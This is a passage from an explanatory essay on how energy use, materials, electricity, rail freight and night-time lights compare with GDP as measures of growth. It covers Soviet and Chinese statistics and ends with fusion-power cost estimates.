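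| Year | Real GDP (trillions of 2017 dollars) | Primary energy (quads) | Energy per head (million Btu) | Energy per dollar (thousand Btu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.5 | 33.5 | 220 | 13.6 |
| 1970 | 5.3 | 66.0 | 322 | 12.4 |
| 1983 | 7.6 | 70.5 | 302 | 9.2 |
| 2007 | 16.8 | 99.0 | 329 | 5.9 |
| 2019 | 20.7 | 96.6 | 294 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | about 23 | 95.5 | about 280 | about 4.1 |

From 1970 to 2025, GDP rose about 4.4-fold and energy use by 45%, so energy intensity fell by two-thirds. Koomey describes energy use after 1973 as more or less flat, which is true of the decade after the first oil shock and of the years since 2000. But between 1983 and 2007, energy use grew by 1.4% a year and GDP by 3.3%. Since 2007, decoupling has been absolute rather than relative, with energy use falling by 4% while GDP grew by almost 40%.

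Electricity use kept up with GDP for longer. EIA's figures for homes, businesses and industry add up to sales of 285 terawatt-hours in 1950 and 1,389 in 1970, an increase of 8.2% a year. From 1970 to 1990, sales rose by 95% and GDP by 89%. Electricity use also stopped keeping up with GDP in the mid-1990s, and Koomey finds no growth in it from 2018 to 2023. It then grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, partly because of data centres. According to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026), generation had been fairly flat since the mid-2000s.

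Britain's energy use has fallen while its GDP has grown. Final energy use rose through the 1980s and 1990s and has fallen since, according to the UK government's *Energy consumption in the UK* (2025). The government's *DUKES 2026* (2026) puts primary energy use in 2025 at 162.5 million tonnes of oil equivalent, the lowest this century and 12% less than in 2019. Britain used somewhat more than 200 million tonnes in 1970, and its real GDP has roughly tripled since, so its energy use per unit of GDP has fallen by about three-quarters. Its electricity use peaked in the mid-2000s and has since fallen by about a fifth.

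Worldwide, decoupling has only been relative. *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (Garrett, Grasselli and Keen, 2022) finds that energy use rose 2.8-fold and GDP 4.5-fold between 1970 and 2019, so energy intensity fell by 38%. *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports further falls of about 1.3% a year up to 2024 and nearly 2% in 2025, which bring the total fall to about 43%. World electricity use reached 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is more than five times its level in the early 1970s, so electricity use has roughly kept pace with GDP.

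### What an observer of energy use would have concluded

The average American used 9% less energy in 2019 than in 1970, while real GDP per head rose 2.4-fold. Between 1970 and 1983, the American economy grew by 44% but total energy use grew by only 7%, as Americans responded to expensive oil by using less of it. Someone who had only the energy figures would have concluded that the economy had almost stopped growing.

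Energy use also reacts strongly to events that matter little for long-run growth. In 2020, American energy use fell by 8%, about four times as much as real GDP. It rose in 2025, partly because of a harsh winter and a switch from gas to coal in power stations, according to the IEA. Coal plants waste more heat than modern gas plants, so the switch raised primary energy use without producing more electricity. The size of the increase is uncertain, as the IEA puts it at more than 2% and the EIA's revised figures put it at 0.9%.

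### Where the missing energy went

If the American economy had used as much energy per dollar of real GDP in 2025 as it did in 1970, it would have needed about 290 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) instead of 95. The difference is about a third of all the energy the world uses. Four common explanations differ in how much of this gap they can account for.

Some of the gap between GDP growth and energy use comes from converting fuel more efficiently. Since 2005, American coal use has fallen by nearly 15 quads, mostly in power stations, and gas has replaced much of it. If all that coal had gone to plants that turned a third of its heat into electricity, gas plants that were 50% efficient could have generated the same amount with about 10 quads. That would save 5 quads, or about 5% of national energy use. Cars, furnaces and refrigerators have also become more efficient, though people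 have offset some of the gains by buying larger cars and heating larger homes.

A shift to services also lowers energy intensity, because a law firm uses much less energy per dollar of sales than a steelworks. The economist Gilbert Metcalf attributed roughly three-quarters of the fall in American energy intensity since 1970 to changes within sectors rather than shifts between them. He calls these changes efficiency, but they include firms moving to more valuable products. A carmaker that sells the same number of cars with better electronics uses less energy per dollar even if its machines are no more efficient. Contucci and colleagues find that GDP per unit of energy in advanced economies has risen almost linearly for 40 years, but they caution that efficiency and changes in what an economy makes cannot be separated using these totals.

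A shift to services can't reduce total energy use by itself. A new law firm next to a steelworks lowers the average energy used per dollar of GDP, but the steelworks still burns as much coal as before. For total energy use to stay flat, the output of energy-heavy goods must stop growing, their makers must use less energy per unit, or the country must import them.

When Americans buy foreign steel, territorial accounts assign the coal used to make it to the country where the mill is, while consumption-based accounts assign it to the country of the final buyer. Researchers calculate consumption-based figures by tracing products back through their suppliers with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The Global Carbon Project does this for carbon dioxide, a reasonable proxy for fossil energy. In recent years, its consumption-based figures have been roughly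 a tenth higher than the territorial ones for the United States and about two-fifths higher for Britain. Imports therefore explain a substantial part of Britain's fall in energy use but little of the gap between GDP and energy use in the United States. Global energy intensity, which counts energy use wherever it occurs, has also fallen by about two-fifths.

Switching from fuels to electricity has probably done less to hold down energy use so far than it could in future. An electric car charged by a coal plant that loses two-thirds of its heat needs about as much primary energy as a petrol car. Solar panels and wind turbines avoid that loss, but wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal power supplied only about 4 of America's 95 quads in 2025, so most of these savings are still to come. The method of counting renewables makes little difference to the trend. If statisticians counted the fuel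 that these sources replace, American energy use would have risen by about 50% since 1970 instead of 45%.

### Ayres and Warr's count of useful work

Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, and his colleague Benjamin Warr argued that GDP was closely tied to useful work rather than to raw energy. They used useful work to explain American growth in the twentieth century in a series of papers and in *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009).

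They begin with exergy, the maximum work a fuel could do in its surroundings. They sort each year's fuel, food and feed by purpose, such as generating electricity, driving vehicles, heating furnaces, warming rooms or feeding draught animals. For each purpose, they estimate the efficiency of that year's equipment and multiply it by the exergy. They then add up the results.

Their measure of efficiency is stricter than the everyday one because it counts heat only as the minimum work needed to supply it. A household boiler may deliver 90% of the energy in its gas as warmth. But if the room is at 20°C and the outside air is at 0°C, a perfect heat pump could provide the same warmth using work equal to 1 − 273/293, or about 7%, of the heat delivered. The boiler's useful work is therefore only about 6% of the energy in the gas. This is why estimates of efficiency for whole economies are low. For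 the United States, they rise from a few per cent in 1900 to somewhat over a tenth in the 1970s.

Ayres and Warr combine useful work, U, with capital, K, and labour, L, in an equation for output that the physicist Reiner Kümmel developed:

Y = U × exp[a(2 − (L + U)/K) + ab(L/U − 1)]

Each quantity is a multiple of its value in 1900, and a and b are parameters fitted to the data. If capital, labour and useful work all double, the exponent stays the same and output doubles. With this equation, Ayres and Warr closely reproduced American GDP from 1900 to the mid-1970s, apart from brief disruptions. Standard models that use only capital and labour leave much of this growth unexplained, and economists attribute the unexplained part to technological progress. Ayres and Warr needed no separate term for technological progress before the mid-1970s, but GDP then began to rise above their estimate. They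 suggested that information technology had become an additional source of growth.

Economists object that the model gives energy far too much influence. Americans spent $1.2 trillion on energy in 2019, about 6% of GDP. In a competitive economy where firms can freely swap one input for another, an input's share of costs should equal the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1%, which is about 0.06% for energy. Doubling energy would then raise output by about 4%. In the Ayres–Warr equation, if a is 0.15 and b is 3 (values chosen here for illustration) and all inputs start at 1, doubling useful work alone raises output by 37%. Ayres and his collaborators reply that firms can't swap freely, because a machine without power produces nothing, no matter how many workers there are. That is true of a given machine, but firms can buy different machines over decades, as they have since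 the 1970s.

A second objection is that this kind of equation can match history closely without being able to predict anything. Garrett and colleagues, who also think energy is central to growth, criticise such equations because modellers take the coefficients from past data and let them vary between periods. Useful work and GDP both rose for most of the century, so a close fit also can't establish which one drove the other.

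Later measurements suggest that American GDP has also grown much faster than useful work in recent decades. Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose from 9% to 15% in Britain between 1960 and 2010 but stayed at about 11% in the United States. Individual American devices improved, but Americans shifted towards uses with low efficiency, such as air conditioning. With constant efficiency, useful work grows only as fast as energy use, which rose by 44% in the United States between 1970 and 2010 while real GDP more than tripled.

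### Garrett's accumulated GDP

The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett accepts that energy use has decoupled from yearly GDP but claims that it is tied to the sum of all past GDP. If Y is world real GDP, W is everything the world has ever produced and E is its yearly energy use, the relation is

W(t) = ∫Y dt, from the beginning of history to year t, and W = wE

where w is a constant. Garrett and colleagues estimate w at 5.50 trillion dollars (in 2019 prices) for each exajoule of yearly energy use, with a margin of 0.21 either way. Between 1970 and 2019, W rose 2.7-fold and energy use 2.8-fold. In Nephologue's *Economic growth* (2019), an essay on his blog, Garrett puts the cost at 5.6 watts of continuous power for every $1,000 ever added to the world's wealth.

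Garrett argues that people use today's energy to run and repair what earlier generations built. A house needs heating long after the year its construction counted toward GDP, and he extends the idea to knowledge and institutions. In most economic models, capital wears out or gets used up. Garrett and colleagues calculate that in a simple model of this kind, new capital would lose half its value within 3.5 years, which they find implausible.

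If w is constant, this also follows:

Y = w × dE/dt

GDP would then depend on how fast energy use is rising, not on how high it is. If world energy use stopped growing, real GDP would be zero. Garrett and colleagues concede that this is "highly counterintuitive". In their interpretation, people would still produce and trade, but decay and inflation would cancel out the gains.

The data are good for energy and recent GDP and poor for the distant past. For energy, Garrett and colleagues average three official and industry series. For GDP, they use World Bank and United Nations figures from 1970 onward and a smooth curve through Maddison's estimates for earlier years back to 1 CE. To estimate the total output accumulated by 1 CE, they assume that this total was growing as fast as population, at 0.059% a year, which makes it equal to about 1,700 years of output at the 1 CE level.

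Garrett's first paper appeared in 2011 alongside two critical commentaries. In *Criticisms from Climatic Change*, Garrett (2014) complains that the critics made a mistake "akin to confusing speed with acceleration". The objection is fair, because a rise in yearly GDP per unit of energy doesn't refute a claim about accumulated GDP. Hanley (2025) tested that claim in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics* by rebuilding the series, and found that W/E has been nearly stable since 1970, with some upward drift. Before 1970 it was far from constant, mainly because Garrett's figures overestimate pre-industrial energy use. Hanley also argues that a ratio of money to energy can't be a constant of nature, since it reflects the changing methods of more than 359 million companies.

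Others disagree about how much the data can establish. In *A response to the Hanley submission critique*, Nolthenius reports an independent check that found the ratio essentially constant since 1970. In *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'*, Blair Fix, who reviewed Hanley (2025), expects the result to depend heavily on the choice of GDP series, because no single way of adjusting for prices is correct. In the same discussion, Andrew Jarvis objects that a sum over all history never subtracts anything, although buildings and machines decay. Garrett replies that inflation already accounts for decay.

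The stability since 1970 is weaker evidence than 50 yearly observations suggest, because W is a running total that changes smoothly, and energy use is fairly smooth too. The data mainly show that W and energy use grew at similar rates, about 2.0% and 2.1% a year, over one half-century. The match also depends on the total for 1970, estimated at about $1,300 trillion. If the true total were 30% lower, W would have grown 3.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and W/E would have risen by more than a fifth. Garrett maintains that large adjustments to the early data have little effect.

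New data allow a better test of whether w is constant. World GDP in 2019 was about $84 trillion, which added 2.4% to W, so a constant w requires energy use to grow by about 2.4% a year. According to the IEA, energy use grew by 2% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Garrett and colleagues claim only that the relation holds over decades, so two years can't disprove it, but another ten years of growth this slow would be strong evidence against it. The relation also has the odd implication that if GDP shrank by the same percentage every year, energy use would have to rise as the economy disappeared, because W would still be rising.

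If Garrett is right, energy use would be a slow indicator of a technological revolution. A sudden doubling of GDP would double the rate at which energy use rises, without immediately changing its level.

### Energy as an input

The most basic objection to measuring growth by energy use is that energy is an input, whereas GDP is meant to measure output. Output can grow while energy use falls if people use energy more efficiently or use more of some other input. If a bakery's loaves can be counted, for example, the count is a better measure of its production than its gas bill.

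Although energy is an input, it can still be a good indicator of output if output per unit of energy changes slowly compared with output itself. American energy use per unit of GDP has fallen by about 2% a year since 1970. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, an error of 2 percentage points is most of the growth. If energy use grew by 30% a year and energy use per unit of GDP still fell by 2%, GDP would grow by about 33%, and energy use would be an adequate guide. Energy use might therefore be a poor measure of growth in the recent history of rich countries but a good one in an industrial explosion.

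This reply assumes that energy intensity would keep changing slowly, which is least certain during a technological revolution. In industrialising England, GDP per unit of energy fell, so energy use overstated growth. A future revolution in software or medicine could raise GDP per unit of energy, so energy use would understate growth. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. Contucci and colleagues find the highest GDP per unit of energy in the poorest group of countries, where people do more of the work by hand. Part of this gap disappears when they include the food energy people need, about 2.9 kilowatt-hours per person per day.

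### Medicine, software and the smartphone

Medicine takes little energy for what it achieves. A daily 20-milligram statin to prevent heart disease adds up to about 7 grams of the drug a year. American life expectancy rose from about 71 years in 1970 to 79 in 2019, while energy use per person fell. Such drugs and a decline in smoking contributed to the rise. Hospitals use a lot of energy, but the amount they use doesn't show whether their treatments work.

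Better software can even reduce energy use. If a delivery company installs a program that finds shorter routes, its vans carry the same parcels with less diesel. GDP includes the program if the company buys it, but an analyst who measures growth by energy use would record only a decline. An analyst who measures output in tonnes would also miss the program, because software has no weight.

A smartphone weighs around 200 grams and has a battery that holds about 15 watt-hours, so charging it fully every day takes 5 or 6 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American's share of national energy use in 2019 was about 86,000 kilowatt-hours. Making the phone and running its network take considerably more energy than charging it, but a device that people use for hours a day is still a tiny part of the total.

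GDP also measures these cases imperfectly, since a cheap drug adds almost nothing to spending however many lives it saves. But GDP includes much of what people pay for medicine, software and phones, while energy use and tonnage by design leave out most of the value of these products.

Flat energy use still shows that rich economies have greatly increased the value of what they produce without a matching increase in the power at their disposal. This may be the most important fact about the period for a military planner or an engineer interested in how much matter a society can move and transform. But energy use does not capture most of the growth in what people received from the economy.

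### Materials kept rising

World material extraction, by contrast, has kept growing. The UN Environment Programme's International Resource Panel estimates that people took about 31 billion tonnes of biomass, fossil fuels, metal ores and other minerals from nature in 1970, and about 107 billion in 2024. Extraction grew by 2.3% a year on average, and extraction per person rose from a little over 8 tonnes to about 13. Growth sped up after 2000, just as American energy use levelled off.

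National figures for material use depend heavily on how statisticians treat trade. The usual measure, domestic material consumption, adds imports to domestic extraction and subtracts exports, counting traded goods at their weight at the border. An imported one-tonne car counts as one tonne, even though making it took many tonnes of ore, coal and rock. The material footprint assigns all those raw materials to the country that buys the car.

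Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated the material footprints of 186 countries in *The material footprint of nations* (2015). They found that material use in advanced economies had decoupled from GDP less than official figures suggested, and in some cases not at all. Across countries, a 10% higher GDP was associated with a material footprint about 6% larger. Imports therefore matter much more for materials than for American energy use.

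Nearly half the material people now extract is sand, gravel, clay and other non-metallic minerals, most of it for construction. Extraction accelerated after 2000 largely because Asian countries were building cities, roads and power stations that rich countries already had. That construction clearly raised the tonnage extracted, while the worldwide spread of smartphones in the same years had no visible effect on it.

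## The Soviet Union and China: physical output as a check on official growth

Officials in the Soviet Union and China set production targets in tonnes and kilowatt-hours, which often distorted what factories made and what officials reported. Economists who distrusted official growth figures used the same kinds of numbers to check them, and this helped expose large exaggerations.

### What Soviet national income left out

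The Soviet Union used the Material Product System instead of calculating GDP. The system covered industries that make, move or sell physical goods, such as farming, manufacturing, construction, freight and trade. Its main total, net material product, left out most services, including education, health care, passenger travel and government. The distinction goes back to Adam Smith and Karl Marx, who regarded only some kinds of work as productive. China used the system until the early 1990s.

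Despite its name, net material product added up output at prices set by officials, so it was no more a physical measure than GDP is. HSE University's *Lost in Recalculation* notes that the accounts also left out much of government and defence, which makes comparisons with American GDP misleading.

Leaving out services also raised measured growth, because industry was growing faster than services. The CIA estimated that Soviet industry and construction grew 8.2% a year between 1950 and 1964, while trade, transport and services grew 4.7%.

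### Targets in tonnes

Gosplan, the state planning committee, balanced supplies in physical units by comparing each major product's planned output, imports and stocks with what factories, households and exporters would need. If there was too little steel, planners could raise the target for steelworks or give users less. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) explains that planners set a few key targets in physical units, such as tonnes of coal and oil or kilowatt-hours of electricity. Machinery and consumer goods were too varied for that, so planners mostly set those targets in roubles.

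A target set in tonnes encourages factories to make heavier goods. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output in tonnes, even though the extra metal gave no more light. A better-known story, about a factory that met its whole target with one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

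Rouble targets had similar effects. Harrison (1997), in *Soviet industrial production, 1928–1950*, cites archival documents from the 1930s on factories that received the same planned price for several grades of a product. These factories could meet their targets most easily by making more of the lower grades. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when an indicator is used to control people's behaviour, they respond in ways that distort it.

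Officials could also change what they counted. During the 1930s they switched, without announcing it, from weighing the grain in barns to estimating the crop standing in the fields. The new figure included grain lost during and after the harvest. For 1952 the government claimed a harvest of about 130 million tonnes, but the later official figure was 92 million.

The worst case of inflated output figures came in China during the Great Leap Forward. In 1958 the leadership set out to double steel output in a year, and villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces. China reported about 11 million tonnes of steel, but about 3 million of those were too poor to use. It also reported 375 million tonnes of grain, nearly twice the later official figure of 200 million. The state took grain from villages based on these inflated reports, which worsened a famine that killed tens of millions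 of people.

### Hidden inflation in the Soviet figures

According to official figures, Soviet industrial production grew 11-fold between 1928 and 1950, and national income eightfold. Western economists estimated that industrial production grew three- to sevenfold and national income two- to threefold. Harrison traces much of the gap to the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", which planners used so that factories could not meet rouble targets by raising prices.

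A new product had no 1926/27 price, so factories usually entered it at the cost of the first small batches, which years of general inflation had raised. Suppose a new pump cost 1,000 roubles to make at first and 400 once the factory mass-produced it. The factory could still count every pump as 1,000 roubles of output. Older goods kept their low 1926/27 prices. New goods, whose output was growing fastest, therefore had too much weight in the total.

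Physical figures for industry were more trustworthy. German forces captured the secret Soviet plan for 1941, which the Americans later obtained, and its data were broadly consistent with the figures the Soviet government had published. The economist Colin Clark had already argued that if officials had been inventing figures, they would have hidden the fall in farm output between 1929 and 1932.

But no single physical series could replace national income. These are the official increases between 1928 and 1950:

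| Product | Increase, 1928–50 |
|---|---|
| Grain | 10% |
| Potatoes | 2-fold |
| Steel | 6-fold |
| Electricity | 18-fold |
| Metal-cutting machine tools | 35-fold |
| Bicycles | 60-fold |
| Road vehicles | 500-fold |

Someone checking the official eightfold rise in national income against electricity would have concluded that it was too low, while someone using grain would have concluded that the economy had barely grown.

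### Bergson, the CIA and Khanin

The American economist Abram Bergson combined Soviet quantities using adjusted Soviet prices as weights. He brought the prices closer to the cost of production, mainly by removing sales taxes and adding back subsidies. The CIA followed his approach from the 1950s. The agency's *Watching the Bear* describes a laborious search for data in Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. The resulting estimate of real GDP relied on physical counts wherever official values were unreliable.

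In 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigorii Khanin argued in "The Cunning Figure", an article in the magazine *Novy Mir*, that Soviet national income had grown six- or sevenfold between 1928 and 1985, or roughly 3.3% a year. The official figure was about 90-fold, or roughly 8.2% a year. Khanin based his estimates partly on physical series, such as electricity, that were harder to inflate than rouble totals. Bergson's estimate for 1928–50 and the CIA's for later years together imply a ninefold increase, much closer to Khanin's figure than to the official one.

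In *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, Harrison (2002) compares the three sets of estimates after 1950. The last row of this table shows the growth rates for each period, compounded.

| Period | Official growth per year | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| 1960–65 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1975–80 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
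| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1985–87 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Total increase, 1950–87 | 10.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 4.0-fold |

All three series show growth slowing, but only the CIA's and Khanin's show it nearly stopping by the late 1970s. Their similar totals support each other less than they seem to, because the CIA estimated gross national product while Khanin estimated net material product, their estimates for the 1950s differ, and both relied on Soviet records of quantities.

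In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), the economic historian Angus Maddison wrote that the CIA's work had considerable merit, particularly on growth rates. Estimates of the level of Soviet income varied much more than estimates of its growth. Harrison lists figures for income per head in the 1980s ranging from 12% to 57% of the American level. The economist Éva Ehrlich used physical indicators and produced two estimates for 1980, 34% and 51%.

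A count of shoes or refrigerators does not show how good they are or whether shoppers can find the ones they want. If Soviet shoes are always half as good as American ones, counting pairs gives the right growth rate but the wrong level. Steel output was also a misleading guide to living standards in 1985, when the Soviet Union made nearly twice as much steel as the United States but its people were far poorer.

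### The Gerschenkron effect

Even with honest records, estimates of Soviet growth depended on which year's prices economists used. An industrialising economy tends to appear to grow much faster when its output is weighted by early prices, which is called the Gerschenkron effect after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Computers similarly raise American growth figures that use an old base year.

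Richard Moorsteen's estimates of Soviet civilian machinery output are a striking example. Each figure is a multiple of output in 1928.

| Prices used as weights | Output in 1937 | Output in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 17.9 | 61.5 |
| 1937 | 8.9 | 31.4 |
| 1955 | 5.5 | 18.0 |

Tractors and motor vehicles rose from 1% of the value of machinery output in 1928 to 37% in 1937, while their prices fell by more than half. At 1928 prices, each mass-produced tractor is still valued as highly as when the country made very few. The choice of prices also has a large effect on estimates of growth for the whole economy. Bergson estimated that national income rose 2.75-fold between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices (about 12% a year) and 1.62-fold at 1937 prices (about 5.5% a year).

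Gerschenkron valued Soviet machinery at American prices from 1939 and found a 5.3-fold increase by 1937. In *A dollar index of Soviet petroleum output, 1927-28 to 1937*, Gerschenkron and Nimitz (1952) valued oil products the same way. American prices avoided the distortions of Soviet ones, but they came from an economy that had already industrialised, so they had much the same effect as late Soviet prices.

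The lowest estimate of growth was not necessarily the best. A Fisher index that Harrison calculates from Moorsteen's figures shows that machinery output grew almost 13-fold by 1937. The official figure, corrected for small workshops missing from the 1928 total, was only about tenfold. Machinery prices were falling in the 1930s, so new machines, unlike other new goods, did not enter the official index at inflated prices.

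Counting machines would not have solved the problem. The Soviet Fordson tractor was replaced by the International, which was twice as heavy and powerful, but a simple count would treat each as one tractor. Moorsteen counted an International as two Fordsons. G. Warren Nutter, who relied on 38 series in physical units, allowed for fewer such improvements. At 1928 prices, he found that machinery output grew 24-fold by 1955, compared with Moorsteen's 61-fold. Harrison thinks Nutter's broad product categories made his estimate too low.

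### Li Keqiang's three figures

China's best-known physical check comes from Li Keqiang, who later became the country's premier. In 2007, as Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province, he told the American ambassador that the province's GDP figures were unreliable. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. *The Economist* turned these into an index in 2010, weighting electricity at 40%, rail freight at 25% and lending at 35%.

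Li reportedly trusted the freight figures because railways charged by weight, and the lending figures because banks charged interest. On this reasoning, the figures are reliable because they determine what somebody pays. Lending, however, is not a physical quantity. Li's distrust of GDP proved justified when Liaoning's governor admitted in 2017 that the province had falsified economic data for years.

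Electricity data can also help locate false reporting. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), Jeremy Wallace compared GDP growth with electricity growth in Chinese provinces. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, which is when officials had the most to gain from reporting good results.

The index works less well when the makeup of the economy changes. In 2015 China's electricity use grew by 0.5% and rail freight fell by 12%. With lending up about 14%, the three weights give growth of around 2%, while official GDP grew by 6.9%. Services, which use relatively little power and freight, had just passed half of GDP and were growing faster than industry, so the index could lag GDP without the hidden slump that some observers suspected. Much of China's rail freight was coal, so weaker demand for coal lowered the index twice, through freight and through the heavy industries that use both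 coal and electricity.

If critics of China's official figures are right, electricity use has since overstated growth. In 2024 it grew by 6.8% and official GDP by 5%, while the research firm Rhodium Group put true GDP growth at 2.4% to 2.8%. The rise in electricity use seems to support the official figure, but it can't settle the dispute because electric cars, data centres and air conditioning can all raise power use faster than output.

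### Night-time lights

Satellites provide a check that doesn't depend on local officials. *Measuring economic growth from outer space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared night-time brightness with GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. The regression controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as lighting habits, and for changes that affected every country in a given year, such as a new satellite.

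The estimated elasticity of GDP with respect to lights was about 0.3. If a country's lights grew 10% more than usual, its GDP would be expected to grow about 3% more than usual. The elasticity is low partly because random errors in measured brightness weaken the estimated relationship.

They then combined the two sources:

estimated growth = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

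The weight λ depends on how reliable a country's accounts are. Lights add very little where the accounts are good. In countries with the worst accounts, official figures and lights get roughly equal weight, so if officials report 6% growth and the estimate from lights is 2%, the best estimate is about 4%. The combined estimates differ from official figures by up to three percentage points a year.

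Henderson and colleagues explain that the method assumes errors in the lights data are unrelated to errors in the national accounts. This is plausible for deliberate exaggeration, since officials who inflate the accounts can't alter the satellite images, but less so for activity missing from both sources, such as unrecorded farm work done in daylight.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez used night-time lights to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. He found that the same increase in lights went with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies, and that differences in economic structure did not explain the gap. He concluded that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. If so, an autocracy that reports 5% growth has typically grown by about 3.7%.

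Checks on China's official growth figures have produced different results. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night-time lights to choose better weights for indicators like Li's. They found no sign of a collapse in 2015 and thought growth might have been higher than reported. Wei Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, used value-added tax records and estimated that official growth was 1.8 percentage points a year too high between 2010 and 2016. The tax records are closer to what GDP is supposed to measure, and firms have little reason to pay tax on sales they never made.

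John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel (2021) tested Chinese indicators against exports to China recorded by its trading partners. They found that official statistics had become better at tracking booms and slowdowns, but that GDP growth had been suspiciously smooth since 2013.

Lighting technology complicates newer comparisons. The satellites that Henderson and colleagues used could not distinguish between very bright places, so they often missed growth in city centres. Their successors are more sensitive but can't detect the blue part of the light from white LEDs. A city that replaces its orange sodium lamps with LEDs can look darker from space even if its streets are just as bright.

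### When a physical check stops working

A physical series is a good check on GDP if the amount of electricity, freight or light per unit of output is fairly stable, and if nobody gains by distorting the series. The first condition may roughly hold over a few years in an economy dominated by heavy industry, but it fails when services expand, drivers switch to electric cars or a new technology creates industries with different needs.

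Chinese energy statistics show why the second condition matters. The economist Thomas Rawski pointed out in 2001 that official GDP had risen by almost 25% between 1997 and 2000 while recorded energy use had fallen by nearly 13%. He concluded that GDP growth was greatly exaggerated. But the government had ordered thousands of small coal mines to close, and many had kept working without reporting their output. Later revisions to the statistics showed energy use rising over those years, so some of the discrepancy had come from errors in the energy data Rawski used to check GDP.

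Electricity use also became a target. China's plan for 2006–10 required a 20% cut in energy use per unit of GDP, and as the deadline approached, local officials cut off power to factories. In Anping county, in Hebei province, the cuts also affected homes, a hospital and traffic lights. Elsewhere, factories ran diesel generators to keep working, so their use of grid electricity fell more than their output.

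## Cheap fusion power: what each measure would show

Coal in England and electricity in China were useful but imperfect guides to growth. Both were expensive, so their users had reason to economise. Suppose instead that fusion power made all energy 90% cheaper over twenty years. Energy use and GDP would then differ greatly as measures of how much had changed.

### Where fusion stands

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In late 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity, and no experiment has produced more electricity than its facility uses (nuclear-news, *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth*, 2026). Only the National Ignition Facility in California has obtained more energy from fusion than it applied to the fuel, according to a post on the blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident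 we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). CFS hopes to be next with SPARC, a demonstration machine it expects to start within months. It also plans a 400-megawatt power plant for the early 2030s (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). About 70% of fusion firms expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026). China is aiming for 2050 (World Nuclear News, *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities*, 2026).

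### Cheap fuel and expensive plants

Fusion fuel would cost almost nothing. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*, writes that 60 kilograms of it could in theory release as much energy as 250,000 tonnes of petrol. At that rate, about 3,300 tonnes a year would match the world's energy supply.

The plants are the expensive part. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, set the cost of raw fuel at zero and ask what else a plant's income has to cover. All the energy has to leave the hot fuel through a surrounding surface, and the particles that carry it gradually wreck that surface. The operator then has to shut the plant down and replace it. In their model, each square metre of surface earns this much a year, in millions of dollars:

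income = 0.00876 × price × power × share of time running × efficiency

Suppose a fusion plant produces 4 megawatts of fusion power per square metre of a surface that lasts 2.5 years and takes six months to replace. The plant then runs 83% of the time. If it turns 35% of its fusion energy into electricity and sells it at $50 per megawatt-hour, after running costs, each square metre earns about $511,000 a year. At $5, it earns $51,000, which has to pay for construction, financing and new surfaces. Doubling the power would wear out the surface twice as fast. Income and the number of replacements a year would both rise by 71%.

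Estimates of the cost of fusion power vary widely. *Techno-Economic Analysis of Fusion Power Plants* (Araiinejad, 2026) puts the construction cost of a mature plant at $8,171 to $22,180 per kilowatt and the cost of its electricity at $140 to $550 per megawatt-hour, compared with $38 to $84 for gas. Operation and maintenance alone cost at least $35 per megawatt-hour. *The Economics of Fusion Energy* (2026), a Duke University paper, gives a lower estimate for mature plants, with a median of $45 per megawatt-hour, and a median of $313 for a first plant. Even $45 is close to what power stations already charge in many markets.

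Building more fusion plants may not lower these costs by much. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* describes an estimate of this effect by Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich. Live in the Future reports that they expect costs to fall by 2% to 8% each time total capacity doubles, whereas energy models usually assume 8% to 20%. The historical figure for solar modules is 23%, according to Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion’s future economics*.

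At solar's rate, a 90% fall in cost takes about nine doublings, so an industry that began with one gigawatt would reach it at roughly 450 gigawatts. At 8%, it takes nearly 28 doublings, or about 200 million gigawatts, more than the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If Tang's estimates are right, then, learning by building will not make fusion 90% cheaper. Cheap fusion requires cheap plants, and those would have to come from something else, such as a much simpler design or robots that do most of the construction.

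### From cheap electricity to cheap energy

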